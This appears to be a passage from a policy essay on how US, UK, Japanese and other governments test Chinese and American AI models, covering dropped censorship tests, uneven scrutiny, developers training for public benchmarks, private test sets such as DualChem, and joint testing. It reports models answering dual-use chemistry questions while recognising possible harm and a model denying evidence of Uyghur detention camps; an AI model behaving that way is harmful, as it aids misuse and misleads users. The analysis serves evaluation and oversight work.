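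In 2026 the priorities reversed. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covers jailbreaks and hijacking but has no narrative test. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He relied on a report in the South China Morning Post. Khanna calls this a "refusal to publish", but CAISI may not have run the tests, in which case it had no findings to withhold.

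The June order probably wasn't the cause, because CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published a month before it, also lacked a narrative test. A more likely reason is that Chinese models had become much better at hacking and CAISI had limited staff. If so, CAISI's testing became less distorted, because it moved towards the more dangerous problem despite the agency's political instructions. But CAISI hasn't explained the change, and there are no results after Kimi K2 Thinking to show whether censorship is increasing.

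Khanna's case for bringing the tests back is that Chinese models are spreading and that the Party intends to use them. The letter quotes the editor of a Party journal, who called AI an "action tool" for reaching foreign audiences. That is a reasonable argument for testing, although the original model's score may be a poor guide to the products that companies build from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes one example. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed. A second model, distilled from it, answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

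The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency found that developers struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models. The two findings are compatible if some developers try harder than others or use different methods. A narrative test would therefore be most useful on the finished product, such as a search engine or a school tutor, whichever country's model it uses.

### Who gets the attention

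If the government focuses on Chinese models, American ones might escape scrutiny. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the testing unit in 2025, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Three months later, the Commerce Department publicised DeepSeek's failures.

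By 2026, though, American developers were getting more government attention. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put beating China ahead of guardrails. The department later removed details of the signed agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In June the department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, going much further than it ever had with a Chinese model.

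The public learned little from this scrutiny. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. Companies publish some outside findings in the documents that accompany their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. These documents are useful, but the company being tested decides what goes into them.

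Remler makes the opposite complaint, that international evaluators gave China "a free pass", and cites UK AISI's early focus on American systems. The institute began work in 2023, but its first separate assessment of a Chinese model was of Kimi K3.

UK AISI had paid some attention to Chinese models. When it published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also cited internal tests of open-weight models from 2025. Its early focus on American models made sense because American companies made the most capable ones and gave the institute access to them. Remler gives no evidence of the favouritism that "free pass" implies, but does identify a real gap, because people could download Chinese models that no government had publicly assessed.

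Other governments have begun to fill that gap. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

The two complaints about attention mostly concern different periods and institutions. British evaluators published too little about Chinese models before 2026, and CAISI has published too little about American ones since 2025. Combining the two records would help only where the evaluators tested for the same things.

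### Training for the test

Publicity can also lead developers to improve their scores without making their models safer. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues named one version of this problem in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with it across dozens of models. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and advertise the resulting rise in its safety score as progress on safety.

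The criticism that safety benchmarks measure general ability applies well to some early national rankings. SafetyBench, from 2023, often tested knowledge, so GPT-4, the most capable model, predictably came first. A benchmark linked to ability can still have some value, because users are safer if a more capable model gives them fewer wrong answers about medicines. But that improvement would have come without any work on safety, so the score doesn't show whether the developer did any.

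Scores on later tests of resistance to attack are less closely tied to general capability. In Gray Swan's hijacking competition, differences in science scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. On tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, weaker models do better, so a country whose models are behind will look safer without having done any safety work.

A more direct way to raise a score is to train on the test or on something very like it. Max Fenkell, a policy executive at Scale AI, told FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale sells evaluations, so it benefits if customers distrust the free ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give a way to look for the problem, because they include a public and a private test of software engineering. These are percentages:

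| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench, a public test of fixing reported bugs, and 36 behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting whole programs. The wider gap could mean that Z.ai trained its model for public benchmarks, but it could also reflect the different skills tested. The pattern also isn't limited to Chinese companies, since Opus 4.8 was six points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench and 17 behind on PortBench. These results are a reason to keep some tests private, but they don't prove that anyone trained on the public one.

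There is no similar pair of scores for refusals. The closest are GLM-5.2's two hijacking results, which were better against public attacks than against new ones. Nobody has shown that national rivalry makes training for the test worse, and companies already had commercial reasons to do it.

### Tests that are harder to distort

Keeping the questions from developers is the most direct defence against training for the test. Scale and CAISI's successor built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that models have not seen. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reports that they answered about half the questions accurately on average, and the best model about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. DualChem uses realistic, ambiguous questions instead of openly malicious ones, where GLM-5.2's safeguards had been weak.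 FedScoop describes the result as a weakness of models in general and doesn't compare countries.

NIST is extending the same idea to other subjects. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a programme that grades models on data used only for the test. NIST calls the programme a "sequestered testbed environment".

Choosing the benchmarks in advance, as CAISI says it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, prevents a tester from dropping the ones that give unwelcome results, but an agency could still withhold the whole report. To guard against that, CAISI would need to announce each evaluation before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that readers could at least count the missing reports. It could keep the details of unreleased models confidential until their release.

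Joint testing offers some protection against suppression, since both governments would have to agree to withhold the results. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release, a little over a month after the reported order to pause. Remler wants close allies to run joint tests regularly. The proposal builds on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods. Remler would add evaluators from places outside the network, such as India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan.

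Remler expects joint results to be harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. They might persuade undecided governments, but Beijing could easily call a group of American allies biased, especially one that included Taiwan. Separate tests such as Japan's also have an advantage over joint ones, because teams that work independently are less likely to make the same mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's classified assessments. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the US government for money rather than on AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

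These designs would fix the imbalance in publication only if the same rule applied to every model. Remler's proposed standard would cover both American and foreign models, but the plan for public testing concentrates on Chinese ones. Government purchasing is one place to start. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. If the two published the same kinds of results for every model on offer, officials could compare an American model's failures with those of a Chinese model or another American one.

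### Does China take part?

China was not among the ten founding members of the international network, which still had ten members in August 2026. No Chinese institution took part in the Kimi K3 assessment. The US government doesn't need China's help to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. But without Chinese partners, it can't easily learn how those models behave behind the filters their developers use in China.

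Chinese evaluators have tested some of the same models separately. CAISI and Concordia AI both examined the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI measured its abilities and cost while Concordia AI also measured its safeguards. Neither side would want to give the other its private questions about weapons or hacking. They could still run the same public hijacking test on the same versions of a few American and Chinese models and publish all the results on an agreed date.
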